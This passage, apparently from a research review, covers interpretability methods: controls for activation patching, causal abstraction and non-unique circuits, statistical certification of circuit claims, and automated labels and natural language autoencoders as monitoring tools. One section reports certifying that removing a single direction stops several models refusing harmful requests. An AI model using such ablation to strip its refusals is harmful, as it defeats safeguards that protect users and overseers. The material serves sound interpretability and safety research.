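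Grant and colleagues keep patches closer to natural activations by adding a term to DAS training that pulls each patched activation towards the average of natural activations with the same intended feature values. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, this reduced the divergence without lowering IIA. On artificial data, directions trained with a version of this term also transferred better to new classes. They warn that reducing divergence lowers the risk of hidden pathways but does not eliminate it. Checking only the size of an edit is also not enough. Tanyel and Ayvaz point out that a patch along one direction can open a hidden pathway even though it never moves the activation further than the full swap does.

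### Controls to look for in a patching result

| Control | Problem if it is missing |
|---|---|
| The effect of copying the whole activation at the same site | Training may have produced most of the reported effect |
| The objective used to learn the direction, and how many sites or candidates the researchers tried | A large effect may reflect what the search rewarded |
| Test prompts with new wording, names and facts | The direction may work only for its training examples |
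| The same search with meaningless labels, and on random weights | The search may be able to force any answer |
| The patch without its disconnected part, rescaled to length 1 | A part that nothing reads may be driving the effect |
| A comparison of patched and natural activations, including which units switch on only after the patch | The patch may work through a hidden pathway |
| Tests in other contexts, scored on whole answers | Side effects may appear only outside the original test |
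| Evidence of which components write the direction and which ones read it | The patch may bypass the route that the model normally uses |

Which of these tests are needed depends on the claim. A developer who wants only to change a model's behaviour can skip the whole-state comparison but needs the tests in other contexts. A claim that the model relies on a learned direction needs the whole-state comparison and evidence of what writes and reads the direction. The whole-state comparison, which copies the whole activation, is also among the easiest controls to run, so a paper that reports a large effect from a learned direction should include it.

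## Whether the evidence singles out one explanation

A patching result can pass all of these controls and still fit more than one explanation of how the network works. More runs reduce the uncertainty in the patching score, but they can't rule out another explanation that predicts the same score.

### Testing a causal diagram

Causal abstraction is the usual framework for testing an explanation of a whole computation. It compares the network with a causal diagram by swapping parts of the activations between runs.

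For the task of judging whether two pairs of objects show the same relation, one possible diagram has two intermediate variables. $B_1$ is 1 if the first two objects are equal, $B_2$ is 1 if the last two are, and the answer is "same" if $B_1 = B_2$. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, describe a small network that implements this diagram. In a version where each object $x_i$ is 0 or 1, the hidden units are

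$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \quad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1), \quad h_3 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_3 - x_4), \quad h_4 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_4 - x_3),$$

and, with $p = h_1 + h_2$ and $q = h_3 + h_4$, the output is

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(|p - q| - 0.99\,(p + q)\big),$$

and the network answers "same" when $y = 0$. The units $h_1$ and $h_2$ are both zero exactly when the first two objects are equal, so together they correspond to $B_1$.

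To test this match, we run the network on a base input, (1, 1, 0, 1), and a source input, (0, 1, 0, 0). The base has one equal pair and one unequal pair, so the correct output is "different". In the source, the first two objects are unequal, so $B_1 = 0$. If we copy that value into the diagram when it runs on the base, both variables are 0 and the output should change to "same". In the network, we replace the base's $(h_1, h_2) = (0, 0)$ with the source's (0, 1). Now $p = q = 1$ and $y = \mathrm{ReLU}(-1.98) = 0$, so the network outputs "same", as the diagram predicts.

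This swap is an interchange intervention. Over a set $\mathcal P$ of base and source inputs, with $N$ for the network's answer and $A$ for the diagram's, interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is

$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal P|} \sum_{(b,s) \in \mathcal P} \mathbf 1\big[N_{b \leftarrow s} = A_{b \leftarrow s}\big].$$

Before swapping, researchers usually apply an alignment map $\varphi$, which reversibly rewrites the activation $h$ in new coordinates. They then swap some coordinates of $\varphi(h)$ and convert the result back with $\varphi^{-1}$. The rotation that distributed alignment search (DAS) learns is one such map. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that even a perfect score, where the network and the diagram agree under all matching interventions, doesn't necessarily show where the network represents each variable.

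### Counting every explanation of a tiny network

If a network is small enough, researchers can list every candidate explanation and count how many pass the tests. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) does this for a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, trained to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network can compute XOR in several ways. One network might check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. Another might check whether the first input is 1 and the second is 0, check for the reverse, and then combine the two results.

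The researchers tested two common strategies. The first is to find a circuit and then interpret it. They ran every possible circuit with the rest of the network deleted, and 85 computed XOR perfectly. For each of these, they searched for ways to label its neurons as logic gates that were consistent with the neurons' activations. They found 45,543 such interpretations, an average of 536 per circuit.

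The second strategy starts with an algorithm and looks for it in the network. Méloux and colleagues tried two algorithms by hand and searched for neurons whose values matched each algorithm's intermediate steps. They found 159 locations with an IIA of 100%, excluding those contained in a more general match. Both algorithms had perfect matches, so a researcher who had thought of only one could have concluded that the network used it.

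Some of these explanations are nearly identical. A perfect circuit with one harmless extra connection counts as another perfect circuit, which inflates the total. XOR also has only four possible inputs, apart from added random noise, so a wrong explanation can fail in only a few cases. But near-duplicates don't explain why two different algorithms fit equally well.

When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but the reduction levelled off at about four gates. They could search only the last few layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits there.

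### Any algorithm fits if the map is flexible enough

Those searches matched variables to sets of neurons. With more flexible alignment maps, it becomes even easier for a wrong explanation to pass.

Suppose a layer's activation is simply the two inputs, $(p, q)$, and later layers output 1 if they differ. One explanation is that this layer holds the first input and the comparison happens later. A rival explanation is that the layer already holds the answer. To test the first, we leave the activation as it is and swap the first number. To test the rival, we use a map that replaces $p$ with the answer $a$, giving $(a, q)$. This map is reversible because $a$ and $q$ together determine $p$. Here is a swap from the source (1, 0) into the base (0, 1):

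| Step | "Holds the first input" | "Holds the answer" |
|---|---|---|
| Base in the new coordinates | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Source in the new coordinates | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Base after swapping the first number | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Converted back to an activation | (1, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Network's output | 0 | 1 |
| Predicted output | 0 | 1 |

Both explanations score 100% on all 16 combinations of base and source inputs. The rival explanation scores this well because its map does the comparison, which the layer has not yet done.

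Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that this works in general. If the alignment map can be any reversible function, any algorithm for a task is a perfect abstraction of any network that solves it. Their theorem makes five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
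- In every layer, each possible output has some activation that would produce it.
- The network has enough neurons, in the right order, to match the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

The second assumption matters most. If every input produces a distinct activation, a flexible enough map can identify the input from its activation, compute whatever variable the algorithm needs, and output that variable as one of the new coordinates.

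The theorem shows only that such a map exists, so the researchers also tried to learn one from data. They tested Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on the indirect-object task. The proposed algorithm records whether the two names appear in the order "A and B … A gave to" or "A and B … B gave to", then picks the other name. With a map built from a reversible neural network, IIA was almost perfect in untrained models of every size, whose weights were still random. These models can't do the task, so the theorem doesn't cover them, and the map must have supplied the missing computation.

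An eight-layer map gave nearly perfect interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) at every stage of training, even though the 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task only around step 3,000. An IIA near 100% with this kind of map is therefore no evidence of what the model learned.

The maps had low IIA when the test sentences used names that were absent from training. For one algorithm in the task with two pairs of objects, IIA stayed around 50% even with the flexible map, although the theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their map was too small.

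### Restricting the map

The obvious response is to forbid flexible maps. Geiger, Harding and Icard do this by defining whether a network implements an algorithm relative to a chosen class of allowed maps. Linear maps are the natural choice because later parts of a network can easily read information that lies along a direction. Geiger and colleagues report that no one had yet found a causal variable with a non-linear representation in a pretrained large language model, although small recurrent networks do contain such representations.

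The Pythia results give this response some support. The linear map came close to perfect IIA only in the fully trained 410-million-parameter model, and its score rose along with the model's ability to do the task. Sutter and colleagues find this suggestive but say they can't justify it formally. They also note that the linear map sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so it may have learned part of the task itself.

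Restricting the map to linear functions does not by itself rule out false matches. The misleading direction that Makelov and colleagues found in GPT-2 came from a linear search. *Parasite Features* (2026) gives conditions under which linear maps combine causally unrelated features to imitate the proposed variable. In one of its tasks, a more flexible kind of linear map let the gender of a sentence's subject control whether the verb was singular or plural. Simple rotations were less prone to false matches but failed to find meaningful representations in the harder tasks, so a restriction strict enough to exclude every false match may also exclude the true one.

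The random-weights control can at least show how much the map contributes, and a rival algorithm can provide a second comparison. If the proposed explanation scores 95% and both comparisons score 50%, the map's flexibility doesn't explain the result. If all three score 95%, the test can't distinguish between them.

### Accepting a set of equivalent explanations

Méloux and colleagues suggest that a unique explanation may not be necessary. Physicists use both the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which start from different quantities and make the same predictions. If several circuits support the same predictions and allow the same control over a model, someone who needs only prediction and control can use any of them.

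The best evidence that this can happen in language models comes from Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. They gave five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, a simple copying task. The model sees five random words, a target word, ten distractors and the same five words again, and it has to output the target. They drew the words from four frequency bands, from rarer to more common, and added a mixed control condition. For each model, they ran the circuit-finding method ACDC three times in each condition, producing 75 circuits in total.

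Here a circuit is a set of edges, the connections that carry one component's output to another. The circuits looked specialised by frequency, since in every model two circuits from the same band shared slightly more edges than two from different bands. But even circuits from the same band differed a great deal. In the largest model, two circuits from the same band shared only 38.5% of their combined edges, compared with 36.6% for two from different bands.

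To test whether the differences mattered, the researchers started with the edges common to all five conditions and added those found in only one band. If the added edges were specialized for rare words, they should have helped mostly with rare words. Instead, they improved performance on other bands by 81% as much as on the same band in the smallest model, and by 97% as much in the largest. Edges that appeared in most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model but the smallest. Swapping internal states between bands also gave no sign of different computations.

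A null result like this could mean the tests are too weak. Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore trained small transformers to follow two different rules depending on a cue, confirmed by ablation that the rules used different components, and ran the same analysis, which detected the difference. For the Pythia models, they calculated that the test could reliably detect a same-band advantage of about 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model. They did not test for differences between token positions or between features inside a component.

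Whole circuits were less interchangeable than individual edges. In the largest model, circuits from the two rarer bands were 92.1% accurate on common words, but circuits from the two more common bands were only 71.7% accurate on rare ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this asymmetry to the rare-word circuits being larger and containing most of the other circuits' edges. A smaller study of subject–verb agreement supported the main result but not the asymmetry.

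The scoring method can hide all of this, because many studies keep every outgoing connection of any component in the circuit, including those the search rejected. Doing so raised measured accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections.

Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that a discovery method picks one circuit from a set of equivalent ones, and that structural differences between circuits are not enough to show that their mechanisms differ. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect equivalent circuits. The number of candidate circuits increases so fast with model size that some with little in common must produce nearly the same output.

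Other studies limit how far the result extends. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) found that circuits from different variants of one task often failed on each other's examples, which suggests that a model can use more than one mechanism for what researchers treat as a single task. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in pretrained models. Alternative circuits were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high.

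Whether a circuit seems unique also depends partly on the size of the pieces it is made of. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports that circuits made of whole components recur from one example to the next but are largely the same for different tasks, while circuits made of single neurons are specific to a task but change from example to example.

A researcher who accepts a set of equivalent explanations can make only the claims that hold for all of them. In the copying task, the researcher can make claims about the shared edges but not about an edge that one search happened to keep. The Boolean networks are a harder case because the surviving explanations disagree about the algorithm, so a researcher who accepts them all cannot claim that the network uses any particular algorithm.

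### Finding the inputs on which an explanation holds

An intermediate IIA is hard to interpret, because an explanation that scores 78% could be slightly wrong everywhere or exactly right for some inputs and useless for the rest. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, propose a way to find out:

1. Keep only the inputs that the model answers correctly.
2. Find a candidate location for the proposed variable, for example with DAS.
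3. Treat each input as a point, and connect two points if swaps between them work in both directions. Then look for large groups in which at least 98% of pairs are connected.
4. Train a classifier to predict which group a new input belongs to.

They tried this on a version of GPT-2 Small trained to compute $(o_1 \wedge o_2) \vee o_3$, where each of the three conditions was true half the time. DAS found an early location that seemed to hold the final answer, with an IIA of about 78%. But in the group of inputs where swaps worked, $o_1 \wedge o_2$ was mostly false, so the answer usually equaled $o_3$, and the location evidently held only $o_3$.

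A short calculation supports this reading. If the location holds only $o_3$, a swap gives the wrong answer only when "$o_1$ and $o_2$" is true for one input and false for the other, and then only half the time. The inputs differ in this way in $2 \times \tfrac14 \times \tfrac34 = \tfrac38$ of random pairs, so the expected IIA is $1 - \tfrac12 \times \tfrac38 \approx 81\%$, close to the measured value.

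Li and colleagues then repeated the procedure for "$o_1$ and $o_2$" and recovered the remaining steps. In this case, better diagnosis singled out one algorithm and ruled out $(o_1 \vee o_3) \wedge (o_2 \vee o_3)$, an alternative that always gives the same final answer but uses different intermediate steps.

Their second test used Gemma-2-2B-Instruct. The model was given ten short statements, such as "John fills a cup with beer", and had to recall a detail from one of them. The proposed explanation was that the model looks up the detail by the statement's position. Swaps worked in both directions for only 24% of input pairs. The inputs that worked were mostly questions about the first three statements or the last one, so the explanation is reasonable at the ends of the list and poor in the middle.

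A high score within a group can also be trivial. In a third test, on the languages spoken in different cities, a direction in Llama-3.1-8B had an overall IIA of 14.3%, but its score reached about 98% within groups of English-speaking or Spanish-speaking cities. Swapping "English" for "English" should change nothing, so a patch with no effect would score just as well. Li and colleagues treat this case as a failure of the direction. A high score within a group is good evidence for an explanation only if the group includes many pairs for which the explanation predicts a change.

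### How many runs a score needs

Suppose that a researcher has settled on an explanation and a way to score it. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, provides a method for deciding how many runs the score needs. It starts with two declarations. The input distribution $\mathcal D$ specifies which prompts the claim covers, and the intervention distribution $\Pi$ specifies which edits it covers and how often each occurs. If $Y(X, I)$ is the score between 0 and 1 for prompt $X$ under intervention $I$, the quantity to estimate is the average

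$$\theta = \mathbb E_{(X, I) \sim \mathcal D \times \Pi}\big[Y(X, I)\big].$$

For IIA, $Y$ is 1 when a swap gives the predicted answer and 0 otherwise. For ablation of a refusal direction, $\Pi$ contains only that edit, and $Y$ could be 1 when the edited model refuses.

The choice of $\Pi$ can determine the result. Asiaee compared a network that reads handwritten digits with a simplified version that kept half the units in one layer. The two networks agreed 99.0% of the time when each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, but only 68.9% of the time when the chance was 50%. A claim that the simplified network is faithful is therefore incomplete without the swap rate.

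If the researcher fixes the number of runs $n$ in advance, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees that the measured average lies within $\varepsilon$ of the true one with probability at least $1 - \delta$, as long as

$$n \ge \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}.$$

For a margin of 5 percentage points and 95% confidence, $\varepsilon = \delta = 0.05$ and

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 40}{2 \times 0.0025} = \frac{3.689}{0.005} \approx 737.8,$$

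so 738 runs are enough. If the edited model refuses 10% of 738 randomly drawn requests, its true refusal rate is between 5% and 15%, with 95% confidence. Halving the margin roughly quadruples the number of runs, to 2,952.

This guarantee fails if the researcher checks the results every hundred runs and stops as soon as they look good. Each check is another chance for luck to push the average over the threshold, so the overall risk of a false claim can be far more than 5%. Asiaee uses bounds that stay valid however often someone looks. The simplest version divides the allowed error among all possible stopping points by giving the $n$th run a share of

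$$\delta_n = \frac{6\delta}{\pi^2 n^2}.$$

These shares add up to $\delta$. Dividing $\delta$ this way widens the margin, which is about 11 percentage points after 738 runs instead of 5. Getting it down to 5 takes about 4,200 runs.

A more efficient bound tests each possible value of the average by betting against it. If the true average were 0.90, nobody betting against 0.90 at fair odds could expect to make money, and the chance of ever multiplying the starting stake by 20 would be at most 5%. If a betting strategy reaches that multiple, the researcher can reject 0.90. This method works well when the scores vary little, and in Asiaee's experiments it typically needed 10 to 30 times fewer runs than the simple bound.

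Asiaee applied both bounds to circuits for the indirect-object task in GPT-2 Small, using the recovery score from activation patching. For a circuit of 13 attention heads, the betting method needed 102 runs to establish an average recovery of at least 90%, while the simple bound needed 1,875. A circuit of only three heads passed in 110 runs. Both results are statistically sound, but they don't establish which of the two is "the" circuit. Asiaee accepts this limit and says the method solves the problem of estimation, not identification.

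The method also needs scores with fixed limits, so any recovery above 100% counts as 100%. This hides the inflated effects that trained directions often have. If a researcher tests many components and reports the best, the allowed probability of error, $\delta$, has to be split across all of them. For the 144 attention heads in GPT-2 Small, dividing $\delta$ by 144 raises the number of runs needed per head from 738 to 1,732.

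### The price of a claim about mechanism

*Same behavior, different mechanism* (November 2026) gives a more general theory of which claims about a network's mechanism an experiment can establish, and how much experimentation this requires at minimum. He, Wu and colleagues (2026) define a "certificate" as a rule that can stop the experiment at any time and assert the claim, but asserts a false claim with probability at most $\alpha$.

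Their central quantity is the information distance $D^*$. Let $\theta$ be the true mechanism, and consider every mechanism $\theta'$ that would make the claim false. For each possible experiment $a$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) measures how much evidence one run provides, on average, for $\theta$ over $\theta'$. The researcher chooses the share $w_a$ of runs to spend on each experiment. Then

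$$D^* = \max_w \; \inf_{\theta'} \; \sum_a w_a\, \mathrm{KL}\big(P_\theta^a \,\|\, P_{\theta'}^a\big),$$

which is the evidence per run against the most stubborn rival under the best experimental plan. If $D^* = 0$, some rival is impossible to distinguish from the truth, and no number of runs will help. If $D^*$ is positive, any certificate that is sure to assert the claim eventually needs an average of at least

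$$\frac{\log(1/\alpha)}{D^*}$$

runs. The researchers prove that an experimenter who knows nothing about the mechanism in advance can approach this minimum as $\alpha$ gets very small.

One claim might be that some small set of attention heads is enough to carry the answer in more than 90% of swaps. The number of swaps needed to support this claim depends on the true success rate of the best such set. The table gives the minimum number for $\alpha = 0.05$, calculated from the KL divergence between that rate and 90%.

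| True success rate | Minimum average number of runs |
|---|---|
| 99% | 42 |
| 95% | 179 |
| 92% | About 1,260 |
| 91% | About 5,230 |

Near the threshold, halving the gap roughly quadruples the resources an audit needs. When He and colleagues audited one recurrent network and six GPT-2 models, the resources they used followed this pattern and were 3.5 to 19 times the minimum.

Some claims have $D^* = 0$ because the experiment doesn't measure anything that differs between the competing explanations. The researchers built two networks of four units, one with loops and one without, that give the same outputs for the same inputs at a chosen delay. Only the network with loops has any integrated information, which one theory of consciousness uses to measure how far a system works as a whole. Input–output tests at that delay can't tell the two networks apart, however many are run. Recording one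 internal unit distinguishes them with odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 runs.

### Equally accurate networks with different circuits

The same theory applies to circuits. He and colleagues define circuit size as the number of components in the smallest set that succeeds in more than a given share of swaps. They trained 30 small recurrent networks to track whether a sequence contained an odd number of ones. All 30 were perfectly accurate. At a threshold of 90%, the circuit had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

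They found a similar spread in language models. GPT-2 Small needed three attention heads for the indirect-object task, while five models with the same architecture, trained from different random seeds, needed two each. Some of the difference comes from the threshold. When they raised it to 95%, the five models no longer agreed, and some needed three heads. A network's circuit size can jump from two to three because its best pair of heads scores just below the threshold instead of just above it, even if little else has changed.

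Contrary to the trend in the earlier studies, exactly one of the 10,296 possible pairs of heads passed the 90% threshold in each of the five retrained models. Requiring the smallest circuit can therefore sometimes leave only one circuit, although it did not in the Boolean networks. The result for the retrained models covers only one task, one threshold and swaps of attention heads at the last token.

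The wording of a claim also affects how many runs it takes to test. A researcher needs only one successful example to show that some set of at most three heads is enough, but showing that no smaller set is enough requires evidence against every smaller set. That took about 1,000 runs for all the single heads in a model and 100,000 to 300,000 for all the pairs. For the first kind of claim, He and colleagues average the evidence over the candidate sets. Multiplying the evidence instead, as a more general test would, took 5 to 143 times as many runs in the GPT-2 models.

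The usual practice is to measure every candidate set on a batch of prompts and report whether any passed. This is unreliable near the passing threshold. When the best set was actually half a percentage point below it, the procedure still produced a pass 38% of the time with 100 prompts and 16% of the time with 2,000. None of 3,600 certified audits resulted in this error.

### 220 of 223 claims

He and colleagues then tested their method on seven instruction-tuned models from the Qwen2.5, SmolLM2 and Granite families, with 0.4 to 7.6 billion parameters. The tasks were indirect-object identification, recalling a country's capital and answering multiple-choice questions. For each model and task, they searched for small sets of heads and estimated the sets' success rates in a pilot study. Before running the real test on fresh prompts, they recorded each claim, its candidate sets and how much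 testing they expected it to need.

They certified 220 of 223 claims, using between 32 and about 45,000 runs per claim. The number of runs fell within the predicted range for 89% of them, more than the 80% the ranges were meant to capture. Every certified set also passed its threshold on a separate sample.

The audit shows that someone with a promising circuit can work out in advance what resources they need to confirm it, and can then usually confirm it. The 220 successes don't mean that nearly all published claims about circuits are true, because the researchers registered only claims that had already passed in the pilot, and ran only those whose predicted resource needs they could meet.

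Accuracy alone was again not enough to identify the circuit. Three Qwen2.5 models recalled capitals with at least 99.9% accuracy, but the 1.5-billion-parameter model needed exactly two attention heads, while the smaller and larger models each needed exactly three.

### What the refusal certificate covers

He and colleagues also audited refusal in the five models that refused most harmful requests. Their candidate directions were differences of averages, as in Arditi and colleagues' work, taken from every layer and each of the last five prompt tokens. Using 120 to 200 runs per model, they certified the claim that removing some direction would stop the model from refusing in more than 90% of cases. On 572 harmful requests, removal reduced the refusal rate from 65–91%, depending on the model, to at most 1.4%. Adding a direction made the models refuse 94.5% to 99.8% of harmless requests.

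The 200 runs certify a narrower claim than the stated conclusion that a model's refusals "depend on one direction". The result covers only one kind of edit, requests like those in the test set, and a score based on whether a refusal phrase appears in the first 12 tokens of the answer. By that score, an answer that turned into gibberish would count as a success. The result also shows only that at least one direction works, which leaves open whether several others would work equally well, as the 11 directions of Joad and colleagues did for steering.

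The certificate also doesn't show that "refusal direction" is the right name. It would be identical if the direction tracked harmfulness and the model refused whatever it had classed as harmful.

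## Whether the words attached to a feature are true of it

As the refusal certificates illustrate, a feature can be real and causal even if its name is wrong. The name still matters, because people use it to decide what to do with the feature. If a latent labelled "deception" responds to fiction, a developer who monitors it will get false alarms on novels.

### Labels written by language models

Researchers often name latents through automated interpretability. One language model labels a latent from the passages that activate it most, and researchers score the label by how well another model can use it to predict where the latent will be active. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) traces the method to a 2023 OpenAI project that labelled neurons in GPT-2.

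A label can score well by naming something that merely tends to accompany what the latent responds to. Suppose a latent responds to requests for help with a crime. Most of its top examples involve weapons, so the first model labels it "weapons". Here is a test of that label on 100 passages:

| Passages | Is the latent active? | Prediction from "weapons" |
|---|---|---|
| 45 requests for help with making weapons | Yes | Yes |
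| 5 requests for help with fraud | Yes | No |
| 3 museum descriptions of swords | No | Yes |
| 47 recipes | No | No |

The label gives the right prediction for 92 passages. It would be wrong on all 100 passages in a new set of 50 fraud requests and 50 museum descriptions, although the latent hasn't changed. According to Šekrst and Geld, the OpenAI team acknowledged that its score can't distinguish a label that describes what a neuron does from one that describes something correlated with it.

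The score also covers only what activates a latent, not what the latent does to later layers. When Chanin shuffled an autoencoder's decoder vectors so that its latents pointed in the wrong directions, the description scores barely changed. Latents from untrained, random networks also get high scores. A proper test of a label needs passages on which the label and competing labels make different predictions. If the label implies something about the model's behaviour, the test also needs an intervention.

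### Natural language autoencoders

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes an activation in ordinary English instead of breaking it into latents. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced the method at Anthropic. It works as follows:

1. The researchers take an activation $h$ from one layer, usually about two-thirds of the way through the model, and scale it to length 1.
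2. The verbalizer, a copy of the same model, receives a prompt asking it to describe a vector. The activation, multiplied by a constant, takes the place of one token in that prompt. The verbalizer writes an explanation $z$ of four or five short snippets.
3. The reconstructor, another copy that stops at the layer $h$ came from, reads only $z$ and outputs a guess $\hat h$.
4. The verbalizer's reward is $-\lVert h - \hat h \rVert_2^2$. Reinforcement learning makes explanations with higher rewards more likely, while ordinary regression trains the reconstructor to guess better.

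The usual measure of success is the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb E\,\lVert h - \hat h \rVert_2^2}{\mathbb E\,\lVert h - \bar h \rVert_2^2},$$

where $\bar h$ is the average activation. If activations lie at an average squared distance of 0.8 from $\bar h$ and of 0.2 from their reconstructions, the FVE is $1 - 0.2/0.8 = 0.75$.

An untrained verbalizer writes nonsense because it has never received an activation in place of a token, so training begins with a warm start. Claude Opus 4.5 read many text snippets and wrote what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each one. The verbalizer learned to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activations from the summaries. This gave an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4. Reinforcement learning then raised it to 0.6 to 0.8, with a penalty for drifting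 too far from the warm-started model.

The reward doesn't depend on whether the text is readable, and in some early runs without the warm start, the explanations became garbled while the FVE went up. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also acknowledge that Claude's summaries introduce unknown biases. Anthropic says in its announcement that it used this reward anyway because nobody knows what an activation encodes, so an explanation's accuracy can't be checked directly. The company instead counts an explanation as good if it leads to an accurate reconstruction.

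### Invented details

Many explanations contain false statements about the text the model was reading, and anyone can check these against the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that general themes were right more often than specific details, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred at several nearby tokens. They advise reading explanations for themes.

*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) measured how often the source text fails to back up explanations from the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models. A judge model split each explanation into separate claims and compared them with the source text. Depending on the NLA, the text contradicted or failed to support 76% to 93% of the claims. In one example, the source gives a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the explanation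 gives the names Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell.

Yet the same explanations carried a lot of correct information. A judge that saw only the explanation picked the true continuation of the text from ten candidates at least 96% of the time, and identified properties such as topic, tense and sentiment with 79% to 86% accuracy. So an explanation can be useful for prediction even when most of its individual claims are unreliable.

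Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat with more training. When Lek and colleagues repeated the training on three other open-model NLAs, unsupported claims and writing defects both increased as reconstruction improved. FVE, which measures reconstruction, had a correlation of 0.78 to 0.96 with an index that averages the two problems. Any two quantities that rise during training will correlate, so this doesn't show that better reconstruction causes more unsupported claims, but it does show that better reconstruction wasn't a sign of fewer false claims in these runs.

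### Identifying an activation without describing it

Šekrst and Geld argue that a good reconstruction shows only that a text contains enough information to identify an activation. The text can still be wrong about what the activation does. Their example is an explanation with two clauses, one linking the activation to apologetic words such as "sorry" and the other interpreting it as a decision by the model to soften bad news. If the reconstructor can reconstruct the activation from the first clause alone, the second can be true, false or missing without affecting the reward.

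One of Anthropic's experiments seems to count against this. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted single claims from explanations and found that deleting a true claim hurt reconstruction more than deleting a false one, although the trend was noisy. But deleting a false claim related to the text also hurt more than deleting an unrelated false claim. Šekrst and Geld take this as evidence that the reconstructor responds to how close the words are to the topic, and that true claims help more because they are usually the closest. All the deleted claims were about the input text, so the experiment didn't test any claim about the model's processing.

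True information can also go unrewarded. Lek and colleagues give the example of an activation that is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. With no explanation, guessing any of the four directions gives an average squared error of $(0 + 2 + 2 + 4)/4 = 2$. Learning that the activation is horizontal rules out two directions, but guessing "right" still gives an average squared error of $(0 + 4)/2 = 2$, so the reward for this information is zero.

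None of this shows that characterising clauses are usually false. If an activation encodes a plan to end a line with "rabbit", mentioning the plan should help the reconstructor, so the reward would favour a true claim about processing. How much the reward favours true claims over false ones is an empirical question.

Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested this on a released autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The test ran an activation's explanation and rival explanations through the reconstructor and checked which output was closest to the real activation. The activation's own explanation won all 320 comparisons with explanations of other activations. It won only 60.2% of comparisons with copies of itself in which another model had changed one claim, such as replacing "trademark" with "copyright". The 95% confidence interval for that result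 is 47% to 73%, so it is compatible with guessing.

The geometry explains why a single false detail costs so little. The reconstruction already misses the true activation by about 22°. Changing one token moves the reconstruction by about 1.6°, almost at right angles to the existing error. The new error is then

$$\arccos(\cos 22^\circ \times \cos 1.6^\circ) \approx 22.06^\circ,$$

which is only 0.06° worse and raises the squared error by about 0.5%. A light paraphrase that kept every claim did more damage, adding 1.78° on average.

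The 60.2% score has a weakness, because Denamganaï had to assume that the NLA's original explanation was true. In Lek and colleagues' tests, the source text contradicted or failed to support 92.6% of the claims from Anthropic's NLA for the same model. If the original claim was already false, the test compared two false claims, and we would expect a score near 50%. The angles don't depend on that assumption, and they show that training rewards the NLA very little for getting any single detail right. The experiment covered one NLA and 35 conversations, and tested only claims about the conversation.

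### Does the verbalizer just restate the text?

A verbalizer could also earn its reward by recovering the input text from the activation and repeating it, which would tell a researcher nothing new about the model. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere et al., 2026) gives this as a reason that a related tool, which answers questions about activations, is hard to evaluate.

This worry arose with earlier verbalizers. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) examined a standard test in which a verbalizer reads activations and answers questions such as which currency a country uses. With Llama 3.1 8B, a trained verbalizer averaged 64%. The same language model also averaged 64% when it received the input text and no activations. In a harder test, they trained a target model on invented facts about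 invented people. Verbalizers that had not learned those facts got none of the answers right, and verbalizers that had learned them often gave them as answers even when the target model had not learned them.

An NLA can't copy a whole document, because its explanations are shorter than the contexts it trains on, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw some verbatim quoting. Quoting would be an effective strategy, since in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026), a reconstructor that read only the last 12 tokens of the original text, with no explanation, reached an FVE of 0.64. That is within the range Anthropic reported for its own NLAs, though on a different model. One of the paper's experimental NLAs, which read activations from 12 positions at once, quoted 11.2 consecutive tokens on average, compared with 2.8 for the standard version.

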